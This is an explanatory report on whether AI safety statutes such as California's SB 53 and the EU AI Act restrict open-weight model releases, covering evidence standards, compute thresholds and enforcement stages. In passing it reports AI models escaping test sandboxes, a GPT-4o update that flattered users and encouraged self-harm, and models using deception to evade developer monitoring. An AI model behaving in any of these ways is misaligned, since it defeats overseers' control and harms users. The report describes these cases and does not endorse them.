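# Are AI safety laws used against open-weight models? What the record shows

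## Open-weight models and the claim about safety laws

Open-weight models are AI models whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on openness in AI, explains that they set how the model prioritises different aspects of its input. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model without further help from the company that trained it. Examples include Meta's Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1.

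Over the same years, the European Union and several US states have passed AI safety statutes, meaning laws whose stated purpose is to reduce severe or systemic harm from AI models. Critics say that governments use or will use these laws to stop developers from publishing weights. That claim can mean several different things, some much easier to prove than others.

### What a developer publishes, and who handles it afterwards

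The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, places the ways developers share a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. At the next level, people can use the model through a particular application, such as the image generator Midjourney. The level after that is an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. In all of these cases the model stays on machines the developer controls, whereas an open-weight release gives other people copies of the model files themselves.

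Full open source requires more than releasing a model's weights. Most downloadable models come without the training data and training code, and many have licences that limit what people may do with them. Meta releases Llama, the report's example, under restrictive conditions and supplies the code for running the model but not for training it. People still call such models "open source", but a legal exemption written for open-source software may not cover a model whose licence restricts its users.

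After a model's weights are released, other parties do much of what the developer of a closed service does itself. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub store and distribute the files. Cloud providers run the model for paying customers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon and Microsoft among the large providers and Together AI and Fireworks among the specialized ones. Modifiers fine-tune the model and often publish the result as a derivative model, which others may modify again. Users can get the model from any of these suppliers or run a copy on their own hardware.

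Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that these chains of modification and redistribution often cross borders and make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm. A regulator dealing with a closed service can usually write to one company, but the developer of an open-weight model may know nothing about the copy in question and cannot change it.

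### Why publication is final

Casper and colleagues illustrate the point with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a comparable fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have taken back the faulty one.

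A hosting site can still delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but notes that motivated people can find copies stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that an update to fix a model works only if downstream developers choose to adopt it.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can neither recall them nor oversee how they are used. The provider of a closed service can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers when the model runs on someone else's computer. It can build safeguards into the model or ship them alongside it, but it cannot make anyone keep them in place.

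These facts are also much of what makes open weights attractive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, and the developer's inability to rescind access or to monitor use. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines is relying on the same lack of oversight that worries a safety regulator. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies these facts. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 2026 against restrictions, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and Anthropic, in a reply disavowing any ban, agreed that nobody can withdraw them.

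The argument matters more because safety statutes mostly aim at the most capable systems, and open models are not far behind the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla of just over four months. A threshold that legislators set with closed models in mind can therefore soon apply to open models too.

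### Four claims that people run together

The claim that safety laws are used against open models can mean four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the laws cover open models, the laws burden open models more heavily than closed ones, somebody has used the laws to restrict a release, or legislators wrote them for that purpose.

Coverage is the easiest to check, because it depends on the law's text. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, has transparency and incident-reporting rules that apply to a large developer whether or not it open-sources its models, according to *SB 53 FAQs*. The developer must publish a safety policy, follow it, and release a model card (a document describing the model) for each frontier model it deploys. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objects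 that SB 53 sets no level of safety for the policy to reach, so a company could in effect declare that it does next to nothing about a risk. If ARI is right, a developer covered by SB 53 can still publish whatever weights it likes, provided it does the paperwork honestly.

A law can also burden open developers more than others even when its text treats everyone alike. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, finds that policy proposals too often assume a single company that builds a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens downstream. His clearest example comes from outside AI safety. A 2025 California law required operating system providers to collect a user's age at account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but a volunteer-run version of Linux may have no central accounts, and the law appeared to cover even people who had only contributed code. Legislators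 later revised the text to exempt providers whose licences let recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software. Slater still supports some regulation of open projects, but he wants each party's duties to depend on what it knows and controls.

*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) attributes the problem to laws that regulate the *release* of models rather than their *deployment*. Large closed developers mostly deploy models inside products and APIs and seldom release them, so a rule on release affects open developers but not their competitors. The essay proposes regulating only deployment. This would spare open developers, but the legal duty would then apply only after release, when an open developer can no longer withdraw the model, which is a serious drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous.

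Some of the extra burden comes from the technology itself, however a law is drafted. Suppose a statute requires every developer to keep a given risk below a given level. A closed developer can do this partly by filtering and monitoring its service, but an open developer has to do it before publication, with whatever safeguards it can build into the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, and adds that nobody has yet articulated risk thresholds specific to them. It is therefore quite plausible that any statute with real safety requirements burdens open developers more. That burden may still be fair, since it may simply reflect a difference in risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records proposals to impose special requirements on open-weight models and proposals to exempt them from ordinary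 ones.

The claim that somebody *has used* a statute to restrict open weights requires evidence of a restrictive order, meaning a binding decision that stops, limits or withdraws a release. Such a decision has a date, an addressee and a legal basis that anyone can look up. A chilling effect, in which a developer abandons or narrows a lawful release because it fears legal consequences, is harder to observe because no authority issues anything. It would be a real loss and would support the critics' broader case, but proving it takes evidence about the developer's reasons.

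Many of the claims about restriction have been forecasts. During the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety testing of very large models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of a "downstream chilling effect" (Fortune, 2024). GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"* quotes the start-up incubator Y Combinator calling the bill's shutdown switch requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". The governor vetoed the bill, so these predictions were never tested. Masnick (2026) also uses "ban" loosely in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, and his headline goes on to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Even if he is right about the effect of Anthropic's proposals, they are still proposals. The Cato Institute, which sees government intervention as the greater danger,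 is more careful and describes what would follow *if* the government restricts the industry.

Finally, a claim about a law's purpose is about what legislators intended, and the law's effect on open models, however large or small, doesn't establish that. Those who suspect a hidden purpose usually point to money. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American laboratories' calls for slower development was "very suspicious", coming just as cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned of a "safety cartel". Both also said they thought the safety concerns were genuine. In any case, legislators may not share the motives of the companies that lobby them.

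Legislators' statements are also limited evidence of what a law would do. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told a sceptical audience "I support open source", according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. His critics feared that the bill's liability rules would deter Meta from publishing weights, which could have happened even if Wiener was sincere. Some people do openly want restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on models that fail, including open-weight models. This is a commentator's recommendation, so it is evidence only of what one side of the debate wants a statute to do.

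### From statute to order

Several stages come between a law passing and a model becoming unavailable, and press reports often describe an early stage as if it were a late one. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out these stages most fully.

First, the text of a law creates duties and powers, which may start long after the legislature has voted. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) dates the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Guidance then explains how the authority interprets the text, but it can arrive late. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a prohibition that began to apply on 2 December 2026, while the guidelines on it were still a draft open for comment until 8 January 2027.

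A request for information is usually the authority's first formal step towards a company. Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation it must draw up under the Act and for anything else needed to assess compliance. A request is not a finding of a breach. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, sent the first requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models, the most capable class under the Act, received additional questions.

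Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* says the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it gathered was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* summary adds that the Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or to source code. Evaluators could download an open-weight model's weights like anyone else, but they would still have to ask the developer for anything it had not released.

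The Act reaches measures that could remove a model only after that. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, that it mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments there, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. The requests are backed by fines, which Stan puts at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The article does not mention that recall is limited for open weights. An order can stop the developer from distributing the files, and perhaps lead hosting sites to take them down, but it cannot reach the copies people already have, so an authority that wanted to keep an open-weight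 model out of circulation would have to act before publication.

Courts have the final say on what a statute permits, so an order that no court has ruled on shows only what an authority was willing to try. EU law gives providers procedural rights before the Commission acts and lets them challenge its binding decisions in the EU courts. In the United States, *Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that an agency's authority to restrict a release must come from Congress, and that requiring prior approval may raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing regime include free-speech protections regardless.

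By late November 2026, the Commission's publicly reported enforcement on general-purpose models consisted of requests for information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported on 9 November that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had said the first actions are always such requests and that investigations may follow. The latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned agents that had escaped from their test environments, not the publication of weights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to use the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories evidently thought that most of these measures had not yet been used.

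### When another law does the restricting

Governments can restrict a model without any AI safety law, and the most drastic example of 2026 involved closed models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

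This episode is good evidence that a government can make a model unavailable overnight, but we can learn very little from it about safety statutes. The Commerce Department relied on export law, which governs who receives a technology and where, and not on any safety statute. Repealing SB 53 or the AI Act would not have changed the department's power. The same reasoning applies to privacy law. A data-protection authority that acts against a chatbot has to make a case about personal data, and it could bring the same case against a closed service.

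The legal basis of a measure can be easy to miss, even when its subject is plainly AI safety. The EU's AI Act prohibits "nudification" systems. On the day that prohibition took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps, but it used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

Critics can fairly reply that a developer whose model has gone offline hardly cares which statute the letter cited. Measures of this kind, like the reported US plans against Chinese models, also suggest that officials will restrict AI models when they think they have grounds. That supports a worry about governments in general, but a claim about safety laws needs a case in which officials used such a law to restrict a model.

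## What would count as evidence

People on both sides of this dispute cite real events, but some of those events prove much more than others. An order taking a model off the market is far stronger evidence than a statute whose definitions include open weights. It helps to decide how strong each kind of evidence is before looking at the cases.

### Six kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

The weakest evidence is a legal text that covers open weights, as SB 53 does. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a frontier model to include letting outsiders copy or modify it, so a developer who posts such a model's weights on Hugging Face takes on the law's duties. That does not establish whether the duties hinder publication, and legislators who only wanted to regulate every large developer would have chosen much the same words.

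A duty that an open release cannot meet, such as shutting down every copy of a model on demand, is more serious. It would work as a ban even if nobody enforced it, because a law-abiding developer would have to keep the weights private. The critic has to show that there is no practical way to comply, not just that complying is expensive. SB 53 seems to avoid this problem in at least one place, because the security practices that a large developer must describe concern only unreleased weights. Even an impossible duty may be an accident, since the drafters may have been thinking only of hosted services. A regulator could then read the duty leniently, or the legislature could amend it, as California's did with its age rule for operating systems.

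An information request about an open model shows only that an authority thinks the law may apply to the developer, since authorities often send the same questions to many companies. In August 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Receiving one of those letters would not show that a developer was contacted because its model was open. The developer would still have to pay someone to write the answer, which is a real cost for a small organisation.

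When officials open an investigation, they have singled out a developer or a model and probably suspect something. What they suspect matters, because an inquiry into copyright paperwork is poor evidence of hostility to published weights. The officials also may not have chosen the target themselves. According to Mondaq, a business that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry. An investigation could therefore begin with a customer's complaint about missing documentation and end without any action.

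One restrictive order against an open-weight release under a safety statute would show that such a law has been used this way, but not whether openness was the reason. Suppose a developer lied about its safety tests and an authority stopped it from distributing the model. A closed developer that told the same lie would presumably receive a similar order. If the authority's written reasons cite the fact that published weights cannot be recalled, then openness contributed to the decision.

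To show that authorities treat open models worse, critics would need a pattern in which authorities restrict open models but not comparable closed ones. In an invented case with 6 open models and 20 closed ones, an authority restricts two models, both open. If it had chosen at random, the chance of both being open would have been 4.6% (15 of 325 possible pairs). That would be suggestive, but the models also have to be comparable in risk. Two models with the same benchmark scores may pose different risks if users can strip the safeguards from one of them. An authority with no bias against openness could produce the same pattern by restricting only the riskier models. Critics would then be right that the law affects open models more, but the difference might be justified.

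### When a developer withdraws a release

Often a developer delays, narrows or drops a release without being ordered to, and somebody blames a law. Five checks help decide whether the law was the cause.

The developer's change of plans has to come after the law passed, or at least after the developer could see the law coming. This timing check is easy to pass, because legislatures and regulators now act on AI so often that almost any delay in 2026 falls close to some legal event.

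The developer's stated reason is better evidence, particularly if the developer gave it early and named a specific provision. But companies that lobby against a law have a motive to blame it, and a company with a disappointing model may also prefer to blame the law. Internal documents or sworn testimony should therefore count for more than a press statement.

The law must also have applied to the release. SB 53, for example, imposes its more extensive duties only on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company might withhold a model because it wrongly believed those duties applied to it. Users would still lose the model, but the cause would be a misunderstanding that better guidance could correct.

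A developer may also withhold a model's weights for reasons other than an AI safety law, such as poor test results, a copyright claim, a different law, or a decision to sell access instead.

Finally, it matters whether the model stayed available where the law did not apply. If a developer withholds a model only in the EU, something about the EU probably caused it, but the cause could be EU privacy or platform rules, which apply in the same territory as the AI Act. Anyone can copy weights across a border, so a developer worried about one jurisdiction may withhold them everywhere. A worldwide withdrawal therefore doesn't rule out the law as the cause.

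xAI's Grok 3 shows how the checks work together. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, and The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported Elon Musk's promise that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Musk repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), but xAI does not appear to have published the weights by late November.

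On this evidence, nobody should attribute the delay in releasing Grok 3's weights to SB 53, though a statement from xAI naming the law would change that. A critic could point out that the law took effect on 1 January 2026, shortly before the promised date, and that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI training, estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the law's threshold of 10^26. But SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a *new* frontier model or a substantially modified one, and xAI has offered Grok 3 since February 2025, so publishing its weights might not trigger the requirement. If it did, xAI would have to publish a report, which is hardly a reason to abandon the release. xAI does not seem to have blamed the law. TechBriefly also describes the company's habit of opening an older model only once its successor has stabilised, which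 would explain the delay.

### What an absence of cases shows

As of late November 2026, there was no known order under an AI safety statute restricting an open-weight release. That is more reassuring the more releases an authority could have restricted.

Suppose that every covered release has the same probability p of meeting a restriction, and that what happens to one release has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of n releases escape is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

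(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 6 the bound is about 39%, and for n = 60 it is about 5%. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of any law's effect. If authorities restricted half of all covered models, the probability of six unrestricted releases in a row would be 1 in 64, so such a record would make that rate hard to defend. If they restricted one model in ten, six unrestricted releases in a row would still happen 53% of the time. Sixty in a row would happen about 0.2% of the time, so that record would be strong evidence against even the one-in-ten rate.

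Both assumptions make the evidence look stronger than it is. Releases are not independent when a single authority decides about all of them. If the Commission has a policy of leaving open models alone in its first year, outsiders can learn little from six untouched releases beyond that one policy. Releases are also not equally exposed, since an authority would presumably act against the most dangerous model first. An authority could also still act in 2027 against a model published in July 2026. Finally, the count leaves out releases that developers abandoned out of fear, so a law that deterred many developers could show no enforcement against those that remained. The uncertainty is therefore wider than the formula suggests.

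### How many releases the laws have covered

The two main thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 10^26 FLOP in California. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders usually estimate it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the common rule 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction and four more to correct the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the active ones. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens for the Chinese company Moonshot AI's model of that name, which gives about 3 × 10^24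 FLOP, less than a third of the EU threshold.

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, but the list stops around mid-2025 and does not separate open models from closed ones. At least four of the 33 now have downloadable weights. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for some of the leading open models of late 2025 and early 2026, and all of those models fall below the 10^25 threshold. Two models from 2026 are too close to the threshold to classify.

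| Open-weight model | Weights published | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Unknown | If trained on more than 16 trillion tokens |
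| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | About 9.4 × 10^24 | Just short, before later training |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Probably not |

The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro combines the 49 billion active parameters in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) with the "more than 32T" training tokens listed by SemiAnalysis, a research firm. At 34 trillion tokens, the model would exceed the EU threshold. It might exceed it even with fewer tokens, because the threshold applies to *cumulative* compute, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains, and the calculation leaves out the compute DeepSeek used after the initial training.

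Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. If Moonshot used no more data than it did for Kimi K2, training compute would be 9.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly below the threshold. If it used as much data as DeepSeek, training compute would be about 2 × 10^25. Kimi K3 is therefore probably above the threshold.

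These estimates are rough. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its "likely" ones to within a factor of ten. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is "confident", but the model could still be over the EU threshold. Epoch also lists 22 other models, some open and some closed, that it believes are below 10^25, though it cannot rule out that they are above it.

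The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so by late November it had held them for less than four months. Moonshot published Kimi K3 six days before they began. The four models clearly above the threshold are older, and the AI Act gives models that were on the EU market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. That grace period covers the three from 2024 and probably Grok 2, which xAI offered as a service before releasing the weights. DeepSeek may have published a model after 2 August, since SemiAnalysis lists a V4-Pro version labelled 0813, apparently for 13 August, but that model may be below the threshold.

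Based on public estimates, no open-weight model is known to have both exceeded 10^25 FLOP and been released while the Commission could act. A broader count would include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro because both were still available after 2 August. With only two models, the upper bound is 78%, which is too high to rule out much.

California's law has been in force for longer, nearly eleven months by late November, but its threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times higher. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was for Grok 4, a closed model. No open-weight model is known to exceed the threshold, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to do so. With no known covered open-weight releases, the upper bound on the restriction rate is 100%. The lack of restrictions under SB 53 is therefore no evidence that California's officials tolerate open weights,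 because as far as anyone can tell they have not yet had a covered open-weight release to consider.

The count would be larger if it included lighter duties. Steptoe reports that the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose from about 10^23 FLOP if it can generate language, or images or video from text. By May 2025, at least 324 models, open and closed, were probably above that level, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Many open developers therefore have paperwork duties towards the EU, and the Commission has the power to restrict their models too. It is not known to have restricted any model in this group, which is some evidence against the idea that it is removing open models from the market on a large scale. This is much weaker evidence about how the Commission will apply the safety duties for systemic-risk models.

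A model can enter the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities as well as its training compute. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that the AI Office can designate models on this basis, and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Designation by capability could matter a good deal for open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones even though Epoch AI estimates that their known training runs are far smaller.

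The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP should rise. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected around 30 notable ones by the start of 2027, with a range of roughly 10 to 80 across its scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. Most may be closed, but even a modest share of open models would make the record of how California's law is used worth examining.

### Enforcement that outsiders cannot see

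This evidence is limited to what is public, and much of the communication between regulators and developers is private. The Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions in August 2026, so outsiders can't tell how many of them publish weights. Mondaq mentions "informal compliance dialogues" with the AI Office. Companies that had skipped these talks were among those that got formal requests about training data, which suggests that others had settled the matter informally. In California, reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the public-records law.

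This secrecy mostly hides the early stages of enforcement. An order against an open-weight model already in use would be much harder to hide, because thousands of people may be downloading the files and would notice if the files disappeared from a hosting site. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 through civil penalties, and a contested penalty would normally leave a court record. Either authority is unlikely to have forced a popular open model offline without anyone reporting it.

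If officials privately raised concerns about an unpublished model and the developer then decided not to release the weights, there would be no order, and no download page would have disappeared. The public would probably learn of it only if someone at the company or the authority talked.

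## State frontier-AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three state frontier-model laws that officials have had much time to enforce. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and the audits in Illinois' SB 315 do not start until 2028. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Most of the current evidence on how these laws treat open weights therefore comes from SB 53.

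### Thresholds and duties

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it starts training a general-purpose model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. It is a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $600 million in 2027 would become large in 2028. A small laboratory owned by a very big company would be large from its first day, because the owner's revenue counts too.

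Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This should help open developers, because many people build software with their models without the developers ever seeing it.

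New York's law uses the same two thresholds and imposes similar duties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Neither New York's duties nor Illinois' audits had begun by late November 2026, so the lack of cases there is no evidence of how officials will treat open models.

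### A large company publishes its weights

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and posts the weights on Hugging Face. No open-weight model is known to have used that much training compute yet, but one may soon.

Posting the weights counts as deployment, which SB 53 defines as letting an outsider use, alter or copy the model or build it into other software. A public download allows all of these, regardless of whether the company charges for the model or what its licence forbids. The only exception is for giving someone the model primarily so that they can develop or evaluate it. The company could therefore send the weights to an outside testing firm a month early without triggering the release duties. It might claim the same exception for a public release under a research-only licence, but that argument would be weak if anyone could download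 and use the files.

Any large company that has started training a model of this size must publish a safety framework on its website, so the framework should already be there by release day. It must describe how the company defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and reduces the risks, how it reviews the results before deciding to deploy, and how it uses outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and decides when a modified model differs enough from the original to need a new report.

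The company must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as the weights. The report must include a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. The company can put all of this in a model card, which most developers already publish. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, provided it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the full version for five years.

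The framework must also describe how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from stealing or altering unreleased model weights. Once a set of weights is released, the provision no longer applies to it, though it still applies to any stronger version the company keeps back. The word "unreleased" is quite important for open developers. Without it, the company would have to explain how it prevents the unauthorised transfer of files that it is giving to everyone, and a hostile official could argue that an open release is itself a breach of the duty.

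### Incidents after release

The company must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and some apply to published weights more readily than others.

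The first is unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of weights that results in death or bodily injury. A person who downloads published weights has permission, so ordinary copying can't qualify. The case is harder if a user removes the safeguards in breach of the licence and then hurts someone. That might be an unauthorised modification, but SB 53 does not settle whether breaching a licence is enough.

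Harm is reportable if it results from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, whether the model is open or closed. A loss of control that causes death or bodily injury is also reportable, although it is unclear what "control" means for a copy the developer never controlled. The last kind of reportable incident is a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This will mostly happen on the developer's own machines, before or apart from any release.

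SB 53's reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident, and the law does not require it to look for incidents among downloaded copies. An open developer may never hear about a harm that a closed developer would find in its logs. The law is less demanding for open releases in this respect, which someone worried about safety could reasonably call a gap.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do so every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. This duty is the same whether or not they publish the weights.

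### Whether California could block the release

SB 53 requires no licence, waiting period or approval. Nobody in the state government has to read the transparency report before the company uploads the files, and the law gives no official the power to recall them. The penalty for a missing report, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework is at most $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that could owe it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties cannot sue over these breaches.

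A company's own promises come closest to blocking an open-weight release. If its framework commits it to keeping weights private whenever a model passes some danger threshold, publishing that model's weights would be a violation. The promise becomes enforceable if a large developer includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Before the law existed, Meta made a similar promise in its first framework, in February 2025, saying it would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk.

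The company can also change its framework. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but the law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). The wording apparently allows a company to loosen its framework, publish the weights the next day and justify the change weeks later. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development near certain red lines.

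California's Unfair Competition Law offers one indirect route to a court order. It lets the Attorney General sue over "unlawful" business practices and seek an injunction, and courts have long accepted a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so an Attorney General could argue that a company acted unlawfully by releasing weights without a transparency report. The judge would most likely order the company to publish the report, but could conceivably order it to stop distributing the weights until it did. That second order would be restrictive and would rest partly on a safety statute. No attempt was known by late November 2026, and the company could end the dispute by publishing the report.

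### Smaller companies and people who modify the weights

If the same company had revenue of $100 million, it would still be a frontier developer, so it would have to publish the basic part of the transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a framework or summaries of risk assessments. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers, so the company would face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring the reporting duties, though the Unfair Competition Law might still apply. It would also have to respect the whistleblower protections, which employees can enforce in court.

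Whether someone who modifies published weights has duties depends on how the laws define a frontier model and a frontier developer. A model's compute includes its original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is arguably still a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if that person has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model with 10^23 FLOP has used a thousandth of that amount, and the better reading is that they have no duties. A company that trained its own base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then used another 4 × 10^25 to improve it would exceed the threshold, because its own compute would total 1.1 × 10^26.

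| | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer | Modifier using under 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish and follow one | No duty | No duty |
| Transparency report at release | Elementary facts and risk summaries | Elementary facts | No duty |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days | No duty |
| Maximum penalty under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None for these duties | None |
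| State approval before release | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

SB 53 requires the original developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, but does not say whether a model is still the developer's own after someone else has retrained it. A cautious company that learned of a disaster involving a modified copy would presumably report it anyway, since reporting is a small burden and the reports are exempt from public-records requests.

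### Enforcement since January 2026

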